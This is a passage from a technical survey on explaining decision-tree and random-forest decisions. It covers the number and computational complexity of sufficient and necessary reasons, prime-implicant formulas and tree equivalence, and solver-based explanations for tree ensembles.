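Audemard and colleagues construct a tree with exponentially many shortest reasons. The tree tests the features x1 to xk in order. For each xi before xk, the tree moves on to the next feature if xi is true. If xi is false, it tests a separate feature yi and returns the value of yi. If the tree reaches xk, it returns the value of xk.

When every feature is true, the decision is yes. The disagreement sets are the k − 1 pairs {x1, y1}, {x2, y2} and so on, followed by {xk}. A sufficient reason consists of xk and one feature from each pair, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ sufficient reasons. Each has k features, so all of them are shortest reasons. For k = 21, the tree has 41 features and 83 nodes, and this decision has 1,048,576 shortest reasons.

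Shallow trees can have even more reasons in total. Take a complete tree in which every node tests a different feature and every test at the bottom has one leaf for each class. A sufficient reason either includes the root's feature and a reason for the branch taken, or omits the root's feature and combines reasons for the same decision from both branches. If each branch has n reasons, the whole tree has n² + n. As the depth increases from one to six, the count grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The tree of depth six has 63 features.

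This count assumes that the instance's value at every test on the bottom level leads to the same class. Audemard and colleagues state that the resulting lower bound holds for every instance, but the lender's tree is a counterexample. It is a complete tree of depth two, so the bound requires at least two reasons, but the refusal of applicant ¬ABC has only one.

The number of sufficient reasons was also large in their experiments. They counted the reasons by translating the disagreement sets into a formula with one solution per reason, compiling the formula into a circuit and counting the solutions. The table shows four of the datasets, the last of which is a set of images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8.

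| Dataset | Sufficient reasons, median | Sufficient reasons, maximum | Shortest reasons, median | Shortest reasons, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 16 | 444 | 2 | 21 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 | 144 |
| spambase | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 4 | 384 |
| mnist38 | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 | 32 | 3,072 |

Counting usually took less than a second. It failed to finish within 100 seconds for some decisions on three datasets, including 203 of the 1,000 decisions on the adult dataset.

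These counts treat each threshold test as a separate feature, which inflates them for datasets with few original features. The adult trees used almost 3,000 threshold tests on average, and some decisions had more than 10²⁰ sufficient reasons. But the version of adult in Izza and colleagues' experiments has only 12 features. If each reason had to be a set of original features, a decision could have at most 924 reasons, because that is the largest number of subsets of 12 features in which no subset contains another. The digit images have hundreds of pixels, so the same kind of limit is too large to be useful for them.

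A user cannot read millions of reasons, and any one of them may be unrepresentative. Audemard and colleagues show two sufficient reasons for the same image that differ in many pixels. They suggest summarising the reasons instead, which is easy to do from the disagreement sets. Once every set that contains another is deleted, the features in sets of size one belong to every sufficient reason, and the features in any remaining set belong to at least one. For one image with 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, 6 pixels were in all of them and 94 were in at least one. Finding the share of reasons that contain a given feature is harder because it requires counting the reasons.

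### Why necessary reasons are easier

To change the decision, an instance must reach a leaf of another class, which requires changing the features in that leaf's disagreement set. The necessary reasons are therefore the disagreement sets that contain no other disagreement set. For "A and (B or C)" with all features true, the necessary reasons are {A} and {B, C}.

A decision cannot have more necessary reasons than the tree has leaves of other classes. An algorithm can list them all in polynomial time and then pick the shortest. Audemard et al. and Huang et al. proved this independently in 2021. In the recidivism experiments, decisions had a median of 54 necessary reasons and a maximum of 145, while some had millions of sufficient reasons. Half of the necessary reasons had three conditions or fewer.

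The argument relies on the tree having a separate leaf for each path. Huang and colleagues can find one necessary reason for a decision graph's decision in polynomial time, but the decision may have too many necessary reasons to list. For example, a graph that computes the majority vote of 21 yes/no features needs 121 test nodes. If all the features are true, changing any 11 of them flips the decision, so each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 features out of 21 is a necessary reason.

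### Listing reasons one after another

Even if the full list is too long, a user might want a few reasons, and then a few more. An algorithm suits this purpose if it produces the first k reasons in time polynomial in k and the size of the classifier. A weaker requirement is that it produces the whole list in time polynomial in the size of the classifier and the length of the list.

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, study both requirements for circuits in which every OR is a choice on one feature and the parts of every AND share no features. Decision trees and ordered decision diagrams are special cases. They prove that all the prime implicants of such a circuit can be listed in a way that meets the stronger requirement.

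To produce the whole list, one can work upwards from the leaves. At an AND, each prime implicant of one part joins with each of the other. At a choice on x, there are three groups:

- terms that guarantee both branches, made by joining a prime implicant of each branch and keeping the weakest results
- prime implicants of the branch for x that do not also guarantee the other branch, with x added
- prime implicants of the branch for ¬x that do not also guarantee the other branch, with ¬x added

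A node has at least as many prime implicants as either of its branches, so the algorithm never spends time on intermediate lists longer than the final one. The version that produces the first k terms works down from the root, searching for a place where the list of terms found so far is incomplete.

This result is about a whole class. Listing only the prime implicants that one instance satisfies, which are its sufficient reasons, seems to be harder. Filtering the full list may waste almost all the work. For the earlier function, which checks whether an odd number of 20 features are true, all 524,288 path terms are prime implicants, but an instance satisfies only one.

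de Colnet and Marquis prove that an algorithm for sufficient reasons that met even the weaker requirement would also work for listing the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets. Whether such an algorithm exists is a long-standing open question. The committee construction shows the connection, because it gives a tree whose disagreement sets are any chosen collection. In practice, software can list reasons by calling a SAT solver repeatedly. After each call it adds a clause that excludes the reason just found.

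### When the reason or the tree is small

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all trees and all lengths, but a user may want only short reasons. Parameterised complexity measures how the running time depends on both the size of the input and a number k, such as the length of the reason. Ideally, k affects only a multiplying factor, so the time grows with input size at the same polynomial rate for every fixed k. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable.

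One can find a reason with at most k of a tree's n features by testing every set of k features, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. With 100 features, there are about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in k, even if every path of the tree tests the features in the same order. Their proof uses the same reduction from committees.

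The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of leaves of the rarer class. If only five leaves have a different class from the instance, there are five disagreement sets, and features that belong to the same sets are interchangeable. This leaves at most 32 kinds of feature, however many features the tree has. Ordyniak and colleagues prove the general result by translating the tree into a circuit with a simple structure. Their result also covers the case where the instance's own class is the rarer one.

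They also consider finding the shortest term that guarantees a given class, without reference to an instance. This problem is also unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the term's length, k, but nobody knows whether it is NP-hard. The proof of parameterised hardness builds a tree whose size grows exponentially with k, which is allowed in parameterised complexity but not in a proof of NP-hardness.

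### Allowing a small probability of error

Sufficient reasons can be long because they have to hold for every possible input. Anchors relaxes this and requires only that a set of feature values preserve the decision with a probability of at least, say, 95% when the other features vary at random. This may allow a shorter explanation, but finding one is harder.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Marcelo Arenas and colleagues that, for a decision tree, it is NP-hard to find a set that meets such a threshold and has no smaller subset that also meets it. This holds even if all inputs are equally likely. With a threshold of 100%, the same task takes polynomial time.

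The deletion procedure fails because fixing another feature can lower the probability. This happens for the lender's applicant AB¬C if all eight instances are equally likely. If only the collateral is fixed, the lender approves three of the four possible applicants, or 75%. If the small loan is fixed too, approval depends only on income and the probability drops to 50%.

As a result, the procedure can stop too early. Suppose a tree has two features, X and Y, each with three equally likely values, and outputs yes if both are 1 or neither is. Take the instance X = 1, Y = 1 and a threshold of 50%. Dropping either feature alone lowers the probability of a yes to one in three, so the procedure keeps both. But dropping both gives a probability of five in nine, above the threshold.

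Bassan and colleagues find that the difficulty disappears if the probability is averaged over all inputs. The task is then to find features that, if known, would preserve the tree's decisions on average. Knowing one more feature never lowers this average, even if it lowers the probability for a particular instance. In the lender's tree, the average is 62.5% for collateral alone and 75% for collateral and loan size together. The deletion procedure therefore works again, and for trees it takes polynomial time if the features are independent. However, this explains the behaviour of the whole tree, not why a particular applicant was refused a loan.

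The table gives the cost of each task for a single decision tree.

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check whether some feature values force the decision | linear time |
| Find one sufficient reason | polynomial time |
| Find a shortest sufficient reason | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient reason with at most k features | roughly nᵏ steps; unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in k |
| List every sufficient reason of a decision | can be exponentially many; no known algorithm is polynomial in the length of the list |
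| List every prime implicant of a class | can be exponentially many; the first k take time polynomial in k and the size of the tree |
| Find every necessary reason | polynomial time |
| Find a minimal set that preserves one decision with a given probability | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal set that preserves decisions with a given probability on average | polynomial time if the features are independent |

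## Reducing a whole tree to its prime implicants or a minimal formula

Decision trees that test features in different orders can compute the same function. For example, a tree for "x1 or x2" can test either feature first. The two versions are equivalent because they make the same decision on every input, but their path formulas differ. Testing x1 first gives x1 ∨ ¬x1x2, while testing x2 first gives x2 ∨ ¬x2x1. Reducing both to the same formula shows that the trees are equivalent and describes the whole tree, not just one decision.

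Learning algorithms often add tests that don't affect the function. In 1998, Zantema's *Decision Trees* gave an example with 16 training cases that all fit the rule "q and r". A standard greedy learner, which picks the test that best separates the cases at each step, starts by testing a third feature, p, and then builds the same tree for "q and r" under both branches.

### Quine-McCluskey step by step

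The first section described how the Quine-McCluskey procedure finds prime implicants by merging the rows of a table. With a tree, it is easier to start from the paths. For the tree that tests x1 first, the steps are:

1. **List the paths.** The paths that end in yes are x1 and ¬x1x2.
2. **Consensus.** Apply the consensus rule from the second section until no new terms appear. The two paths disagree only on x1, and leaving it out gives x2.
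3. **Absorption.** Delete every term that contains all the literals of another term. Since ¬x1x2 contains x2, it goes. The remaining terms, x1 and x2, are the prime implicants.
4. **Covering.** Choose the fewest prime implicants that together cover every input with the decision yes. Only x1 covers the input where x1 is true and x2 is false, and only x2 covers the opposite case, so both stay.

The result is x1 ∨ x2. The other tree starts with the terms x2 and ¬x2x1. Consensus adds x1, and absorption deletes ¬x2x1, leaving the same result. For the decision "no", both trees have a single path, ¬x1¬x2, which is already prime.

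In this example, covering removes nothing. The lender's function has three prime implicants, and the table shows which approved applicants each one covers.

| Approved applicant | AB | AC | B¬C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ✓ | ✓ | |
| AB¬C | ✓ | | ✓ |
| A¬BC | | ✓ | |
| ¬AB¬C | | | ✓ |

Covering the last two rows requires both AC and B¬C. These terms also cover the first two rows, so the smallest formula is AC ∨ B¬C, which leaves out AB.

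### One full list, but sometimes several smallest formulas

The OR of all the prime implicants is the Blake canonical form, which Archie Blake described in his 1937 doctoral thesis. Each function has exactly one, because the prime implicants depend only on the function. Two trees are therefore equivalent if and only if they have the same prime implicants.

A smallest formula may not be unique. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example with four yes/no features in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*. If the features are w, x, y and z, in that order, and 1 means true, the function is true of eight inputs:

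0000, 0001, 0101, 0111, 1111, 1110, 1010, 1000

Each input differs from the next in one feature, and the last differs from the first in one feature, so the inputs form a ring. Each of the eight prime implicants covers two neighbours on the ring. Four of them are enough to cover all the inputs, but there are two ways to choose the four:

- ¬w¬x¬y ∨ ¬wxz ∨ wxy ∨ w¬x¬z
- ¬x¬y¬z ∨ ¬w¬yz ∨ xyz ∨ wy¬z

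The two formulas express the same function but share no terms, so a program that compares trees by their smallest formulas could wrongly classify equivalent trees as different.

A smallest formula never has more terms than the tree has paths to yes, because each of those paths can be shortened to a prime implicant. The full list of prime implicants can exceed that number.

### Replacing a tree with two formulas

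McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, convert a tree into a smallest formula for yes and a smallest formula for no. They prove four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the formulas make the same decision as the tree on every complete instance.
- **Completeness:** if values are missing, the formulas give a decision exactly when every way of filling the gaps leads to that decision.
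- **Succinctness:** no term contains an unnecessary condition.
- **Resolution of equivalence:** two trees have the same formulas if and only if they are equivalent.

Completeness sometimes requires an extra simplification. Suppose a loan applicant has collateral and an income, but the loan size is missing. The known values satisfy neither AC nor B¬C, but substituting them into the formula leaves C ∨ ¬C, which is always true, so the decision is to approve. The Blake canonical form doesn't need this simplification because it includes the term AB, which the known values satisfy.

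The fourth property requires a consistent choice when a function has several smallest formulas. McTavish and colleagues therefore sort the rows of the table and the prime implicants before the covering step, and require that step to always produce the same output for the same input.

### Equivalent trees among the near-optimal ones

Many trees may fit a dataset almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose score on the training data is within a chosen distance of the best. McTavish and colleagues used a program that lists every such tree. They limited the trees to three levels of tests, added a penalty of 0.01 per leaf to the error rate, and kept every tree within 0.02 of the best score.

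For the compas data, which records whether police rearrested 6,907 people within two years, the set contained 12,785 trees on average over five versions of the training data. Removing trivial variants, in which a final test led to the same class either way, left 3,913 trees, and comparing formulas reduced the number to 2,135. The method at least halved the number of trees on all but one of the study's twelve datasets, and that one had only two near-optimal trees.

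Even the lower number counts some trees more than once, because the method turns each threshold into a separate Boolean variable and treats every combination of these variables as possible. Suppose one tree answers yes if age is below 30, and another checks first that age is below 40 and then that it is below 30. The two trees make the same decision for every person, but the method reduces them to "below 30" and "below 30 and below 40" and counts two functions. The second formula also contains an unnecessary condition, so the proof of succinctness holds only for the Boolean variables, not for the original features. PyXAI has the same problem when its domain theory is switched off.

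In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) account for the fact that an age below 30 is also below 40. The table compares the counts.

| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without trivial variants | Distinct functions, thresholds separate | Distinct functions, thresholds related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
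| wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| FICO (loan repayment) | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |

On the compas data, about one tree in twenty remains. The new method accounts for relationships between thresholds on the same feature, but not between thresholds on different features. Some of the remaining Wisconsin trees may therefore differ only on impossible inputs, such as a cell nucleus with a large area and a small perimeter.

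### Missing values, feature importance and cost

Imputation, the usual way to handle a missing value, fills the gap with an estimate. If the formulas give a decision without the missing value, imputation is unnecessary because every estimate would lead to the same decision. McTavish and colleagues tested how often this happens by deleting values at random from four datasets and classifying the instances with trees of three levels. With half the values missing, the formulas could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many instances as the method of following a path through the tree, which stops at the first test with a missing value.

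That experiment deleted the answer to each threshold test separately, so an instance could lack the answer to "age below 30" but keep the answer to "age below 40". When a real record lacks one of these answers, it usually lacks both, because the age itself is missing. When the researchers deleted whole features instead, the formulas could classify fewer instances, but still substantially more than could be classified by following a path through the tree.

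Equivalent trees can also assign different importance scores to the same feature. Gini importance scores a feature by how well its tests separate the classes in the training data. In a tree for "x1 and x2", with all four inputs equally common, the feature tested second scores twice as high as the one tested first. Reversing the order of the tests swaps the scores without changing any decision.

The same problem affects methods that average feature importance over many near-optimal trees, because they count a function once for each tree that expresses it. McTavish and colleagues tested one such method on artificial data for which they knew the true importance of three features. Keeping one tree per function reduced the error for each feature by a little over a fifth. On the COMPAS data, the correction made the number of prior offences look more important and age less so. The shifts were small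 but statistically significant.

The third application is reducing the cost of obtaining features, such as the results of medical tests. A user can stop buying features as soon as the known values satisfy any term in the Blake canonical form. The full list of terms is more useful here than a smallest formula because it contains every minimal set of values at which the user can stop. McTavish and colleagues gave each feature a random cost from 1 to 10 and used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn which feature to buy next. This was cheaper on average than buying features in the tree's order on every dataset but one, where the tree had only one test. It also reduced the cost for some trees that another program had already optimised for cost, because that program calculates cost as if the user follows the tree from the top.

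### A small tree with exponentially many prime implicants

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the formulas can take exponential time and memory to compute, and that none of these tasks needs them. Their example is a family of trees with r pairs of features and one extra feature. For each pair in turn:

- If both features are false, the tree answers no.
- If exactly one is true, it answers yes.
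- If both are true, it moves on to the next pair.

After the last pair, the tree returns the value of the extra feature. The tree has 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes, counting leaves.

The tree resembles the one by Audemard and colleagues in the previous section, and the same argument gives 2ʳ sufficient reasons for the decision when every feature is true. These are all prime implicants for yes, but the full list has 3 × 2ʳ − 2 terms because it also includes some that explain other instances, such as "the first feature is true and the second is false". Only 2r + 1 paths lead to yes, so a smallest formula has at most 2r + 1 terms. With six pairs, Quine-McCluskey generates 190 prime implicants, although a smallest formula has at most 13 terms.

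McTavish and colleagues used the Quine-McCluskey routine in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev timed that routine and wrote a program that finds only the prime implicants.

| r | Nodes | Prime implicants for yes | SymPy routine (seconds) | Prime implicants alone (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 33 | 94 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 39 | 190 | 2,789 | 11 |
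| 7 | 45 | 382 | stopped after 150,000 | 161 |
| 9 | 57 | 1,534 | – | 64,459 |

These times reflect the software more than the difficulty of the problem. The bottom-up method of de Colnet and Marquis takes time polynomial in the size of the tree and the length of the list, and a list of 1,534 terms is short. In this family, adding a pair of features turns a list of n terms into one of 2n + 2, so nine simple rounds produce all 1,534. For large trees, however, the list is too long for any software to produce. With r = 200, the tree has 1,203 nodes, but the list has more than 10⁶⁰ terms.

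The second objection is that the comparison will wrongly report a difference between two equivalent trees if the covering step returns different smallest formulas for them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the proof that this cannot happen if the terms are in order and the step is deterministic. McTavish and colleagues told them that they had inspected and tested the code of SymPy's routine, but nobody has formally verified that it is deterministic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give no example of the routine failing in this way. Such a failure could only make equivalent trees look different, so it could not have exaggerated the number of duplicates in the Rashomon sets. Comparing the full lists of prime implicants would avoid the risk, since equivalent trees have the same list.

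### Comparing two trees path by path

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev test whether two trees are equivalent without using a formula. They compare each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different class. If an input can follow both paths, the trees disagree on that input. If none of these pairs shares an input, the trees are equivalent.

The two trees for "x1 or x2" have four pairs of paths to compare.

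| Path in the tree that tests x1 first | Path in the tree that tests x2 first | They conflict on |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (yes) | ¬x2¬x1 (no) | x1 |
| ¬x1x2 (yes) | ¬x2¬x1 (no) | x2 |
| ¬x1¬x2 (no) | x2 (yes) | x2 |
| ¬x1¬x2 (no) | ¬x2x1 (yes) | x1 |

Every pair conflicts, so the trees are equivalent. A tree for "x1 and x2", by contrast, has the path x1¬x2, which ends in no. An input on this path follows the path x1 to yes in the first tree, so those trees are not equivalent.

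To check whether two paths conflict, the method combines their conditions on each feature and looks for a value that satisfies all of them. It therefore handles thresholds correctly, recognizing, for example, that no age is both below 30 and at least 40. It also works for more than two classes. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, multiplied by the size of the smaller tree.

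Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compared a tree from their family with a copy in which they had changed the class of one leaf. The comparison took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees with 6,003 nodes.

In 1998, Zantema gave an efficient method for checking whether two decision trees are equivalent. It works down the first tree, and at each test it makes two simplified copies of the second tree, one for each answer, with all tests of that feature removed. The trees are equivalent if, at every leaf of the first tree, all the leaves left in the corresponding copy have the same class as that leaf. The time is roughly proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, but the method does not cover numeric thresholds. Zantema also proved that any tree can be turned into any equivalent one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring tests and adding or removing tests that are repeated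 or have identical branches.

The other tasks do not need the formulas either. The walk from the previous section, which follows every branch at a missing feature, determines whether the known values force a decision. A buyer can use the same walk to decide when to stop paying for features, and the deletion procedure removes unnecessary conditions from an explanation.

### What the formulas are still good for

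McTavish and colleagues designed their method for small trees. A tree with three levels has at most seven tests, so its table has at most 128 rows, and Quine-McCluskey is practical. Computing time rises quickly with depth. When they repeated the missing-data experiment with deeper trees, the runs on two datasets did not finish within 12 hours, and the researchers had to skip the simplification step for instances with more than eight variables. Trees used in practice can be much larger. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite one with 161 nodes and 20 numeric features for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

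A later version of the 2025 paper added a method for handling missing values that takes time linear in the number of leaves. The method is essentially the walk described above, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that earlier work had already solved this problem. The two sides now agree that the formulas are unnecessary for this purpose.

The formulas are still useful as descriptions of the whole tree. Someone who wants to know when a lender approves loans can read AC ∨ B¬C without following any branches. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that the covering step may help interpretability, though neither paper tests whether people understand the formulas better than the tree. Once the formulas exist, they also provide a short explanation for any decision with almost no extra computation, but the deletion procedure is already so fast on trees that this saving matters little.

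The dispute did settle how to test for equivalence. In their 2026 paper, McTavish and colleagues replaced Quine-McCluskey with a direct comparison of two trees' paths, which takes time proportional to the product of the trees' numbers of leaves. They note that this method is weaker for large collections, because 12,785 trees form about 82 million pairs.

They keep a list of test inputs that distinguishes all the distinct trees found so far. Each candidate tree first classifies these inputs. If its outputs differ from those of every kept tree, it must be distinct. If they match those of one tree, a direct comparison either proves the two equivalent or finds an input on which they differ, which is then added to the list. Each candidate needs at most one direct comparison. In experiments on Rashomon sets, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than either earlier approach, especially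 for large sets.

### Finding the smallest equivalent tree

Some users may want a smaller tree instead of a formula. Testing whether two trees are equivalent is easy, but Zantema and Bodlaender proved in *Finding small equivalent decision trees is hard* (1999) that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard.

For small trees, the 2026 paper solves the problem with a program that finds optimal trees for a dataset. Each leaf of the original tree becomes one row of an artificial dataset, with a column for each test. An entry is true or false if the path to the leaf determines the answer, and unknown otherwise. The program sends a row down both branches when the answer is unknown, and looks for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly. That tree is equivalent to the original. This step is unnecessary for a Rashomon set because the score penalises every leaf, so the best-scoring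 tree for each function is already the smallest.

McTavish and colleagues applied the method to AdaBoost, which trains a series of small trees and combines their weighted votes. They replaced each group of equivalent trees with a single smallest tree that has the group's total weight, which preserves every decision and predicted probability. In ensembles of 100 trees with three levels each, this cut the total number of leaves by 80% on the compas data and by 15% to 27% on eight of the other eleven datasets. Simplifying each ensemble took less than a second.

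## Compiling random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class of each input, and the class with the most votes is the decision. The learning algorithm gives each tree a different random sample of the training data and the features, so the trees make different mistakes. Forests are usually more accurate than single trees, but they are harder to read because no single path through a tree explains the result.

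The lender's function can serve as an example again. Suppose the lender replaces the tree with a forest of three trees:

- Tree 1 votes to approve anyone who has collateral (A).
- Tree 2 votes to approve anyone who has an income (B).
- Tree 3 tests for collateral first. For applicants with collateral it votes to approve only large loans, and for applicants without collateral only small ones. Its formula is AC ∨ ¬A¬C.

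This forest decides by majority vote among its three trees. It makes the same decision as the lender's tree on all eight applicants, so the prime implicants for approval are still AB, AC and B¬C.

### Why a vote is harder to explain than a path

Some reasons work by fixing the votes of particular trees. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* gives the example of a three-tree forest that predicts heart disease. If a patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, the first and third trees vote yes, whatever the patient's weight and circulation. In the lender's forest, AB fixes the votes of trees 1 and 2 in the same way.

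The reason B¬C is different because it guarantees two votes for approval, but not always from the same trees. An income secures the vote of tree 2, but a small loan secures neither of the others. If the applicant has collateral, only tree 1 adds a second vote; otherwise, only tree 3 does. Examining the trees one at a time therefore cannot reveal this reason.

A counterexample to a proposed reason has to follow one path in every tree, and the paths must agree on the features they share. A forest of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has more than 10¹²⁰ combinations of leaves. Most of them are contradictory, but no known method quickly finds a counterexample among the rest in every case. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking whether a given set of feature values forces a forest's decision is coNP-complete, meaning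 that the problem is in coNP and is as hard as any problem there.

A sufficient reason must also be minimal. Deciding whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason therefore combines two questions:

- Do the values force the decision? One counterexample is enough to prove that they do not, so this question is in coNP.
- Does dropping any one of them break the guarantee? One counterexample for each value is enough to prove that it does, so this question is in NP.

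Problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question in this way form the class Dᴾ. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* proves that the problem is Dᴾ-complete. The proof turns any DNF into a forest. Each of the n terms becomes a tree that votes yes only when the term is true, and another n − 1 trees always vote yes. One true term is then enough for a majority of the 2n − 1 votes. For example, AC ∨ B¬C becomes a tree for AC, a tree for B¬C and one tree that always votes yes. Since a small forest can represent any DNF, explaining forests is at least as hard as explaining DNFs, for which the problem was already known to be Dᴾ-complete.

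| Task | One tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether some values force the decision | linear time | coNP-complete |
| Check whether some values are a sufficient reason | polynomial time | Dᴾ-complete |
| Decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

### Asking a solver

The deletion procedure from the first section still works for forests, but it needs a solver for each check. The encoding in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* has three parts:

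1. **Paths.** For every tree and class, an auxiliary variable means "this tree votes for this class". Each path implies the vote at its leaf, and each tree casts exactly one vote.
2. **The count.** Further clauses require some other class to beat the class that the forest actually chose. With many classes, this would take one comparison for each rival. The encoding needs only two, because the solver can choose which rival to compare. There are two and not one because ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so rivals before and after the chosen class face slightly different thresholds.
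3. **The instance.** One removable clause for each feature states its value.

For the applicant AB¬C, the procedure returns B¬C, as before. It drops A because the solver finds no applicant with an income and a small loan who gets two votes for refusal. It keeps B because trees 1 and 2 refuse an applicant with neither collateral nor income, and it keeps ¬C because trees 1 and 3 refuse an applicant with no collateral who wants a large loan.

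These queries are fast in practice despite the worst-case result. The experiments covered 32 datasets, with forests of 100 trees between three and eight levels deep. On all but three datasets, computing a sufficient reason took less than a second on average. The solver was faster than Anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 decisions, even though Anchors does not guarantee that its explanations are sufficient.

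The encoding assumes that the trees vote, but the popular scikit-learn library averages their class probabilities, so the experimenters had to modify it. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* with a common model in which each leaf has a class and a weight. If all the weights are 1, the model is a majority vote. Other weights give weighted forests and boosted trees.

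### Boosted trees and optimisation

In a boosted-tree model, each tree belongs to one class and adds a positive or negative score to that class's total. The model predicts the class with the highest total. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues illustrate this in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* with a model that has two trees for each of three iris species. For a flower with petals 1.4 long, the totals are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica.

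Petal length alone is a sufficient reason for "setosa". While it stays at 1.4, the scores for setosa and virginica cannot change. The score for versicolor can rise if the sepals are narrower, but only to 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, which is still below 0.723.

Sums of decimal weights are awkward to express in clauses, so Ignatiev and colleagues leave them out and treat each check as an optimisation problem. The compulsory clauses describe the trees and the feature values that are still fixed, and each leaf's score is used as a weight. For each rival class, a MaxSAT solver looks for the input that maximises the rival's total score minus the predicted class's. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed values guarantee the decision. The solver can often stop early, since only the sign of the maximum matters, and it reuses information from earlier checks.

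Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class. It took 3.2 seconds on average, and 42 seconds at most, to find a sufficient reason. An earlier method, whose solver handled the sums directly, took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes at most.

### Answer-set programming

In answer-set programming, the user writes rules that describe a valid solution, and a solver lists the solutions. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) chose it in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* because the rules are short and users can add their own preferences. They compared their programs with PyXAI on 20 datasets, using forests of 100 trees up to six levels deep. The table shows how often each method finished within 100 seconds.

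| Task | PyXAI | Answer-set programming |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One necessary reason | 60.8% | 100% |
| All necessary reasons | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One majority reason | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majority reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |

Neither method is better at everything, and both usually fail to list all the reasons for a forest of this size. Takemura and colleagues attribute the limits of their method partly to memory use, because the solver has to write out every instance of every rule before it starts searching.

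Their programs treat thresholds on the same feature as unrelated, as PyXAI does by default, so one of their example explanations contains both "x1 at most 2" and "x1 at most 3".

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva observe in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous. They propose instead explaining ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure.

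### Majority reasons

Audemard and colleagues avoid the solver by computing a slightly different kind of explanation, the majority reason (they write "majoritary reason"). It is a minimal subset of the instance's values that forces the decision in more than half of the trees, each considered separately. The deletion procedure can find one in polynomial time, because each check only requires traversing every tree.

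A majority reason always guarantees the forest's decision, but it may contain features that the decision does not need. For an applicant who has an income but no collateral and wants a small loan, trees 2 and 3 vote to approve. Tree 3 votes to approve only if the applicant has no collateral and the loan is small, so the only majority reason is the whole instance, ¬AB¬C. The sufficient reason is B¬C. Audemard and colleagues prove that, with three or more trees, even the shortest majority reason can be longer than every sufficient reason by any number of features.

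This rarely seems to matter in practice. On 15 datasets, Audemard and colleagues found that majority reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons a solver returned. This can happen because a decision can have many sufficient reasons of different lengths, and a solver may return a long one. The comparison also favoured majority reasons, because the researchers kept the shortest result from 50 random deletion orders but computed only one sufficient reason.

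Finding a shortest majority reason is NP-hard, but easier than finding a shortest sufficient reason. With a limit of 600 seconds, the researchers found a shortest sufficient reason for only 10 of 3,750 decisions. A MaxSAT solver found shortest majority reasons for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students get jobs. The solver did not finish for a forest of 85 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s, but after 10 seconds it had found explanations much shorter than the sufficient reasons.

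Boosted trees have a similar shortcut. One can add up the lowest score that each tree can give under the remaining values, instead of finding the lowest total score that those values allow. If the sum still favours the predicted class, the values guarantee the decision.

### Why an encoding with auxiliary variables is not a class formula

The solver's encoding describes the forest correctly, so it may seem that one could simply compute its prime implicants. For the lender's forest, with v1, v2 and v3 for the votes to approve, the encoding of "approve" is

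(v1 ⇔ A) ∧ (v2 ⇔ B) ∧ (v3 ⇔ (AC ∨ ¬A¬C)) ∧ (at least two of v1, v2, v3)

where ⇔ means "has the same truth value as". The class formula is true whenever A and B are true. The encoding is not, because it becomes false if v1 is false while A is true. No applicant corresponds to that combination, but the formula allows it. AB is therefore not an implicant of the encoding.

An implicant of this encoding has to fix all six variables, because leaving any vote or feature open would allow a vote to differ from its tree's output. The encoding has four prime implicants, one for each approved applicant, and each repeats the whole instance together with the votes. Exactly-one constraints caused the same problem in one-hot encodings.

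As with those encodings, a solver is unaffected because it only tests consistency. But Ji and Darwiche point out that such an encoding cannot be used directly to compute complete or general reasons.

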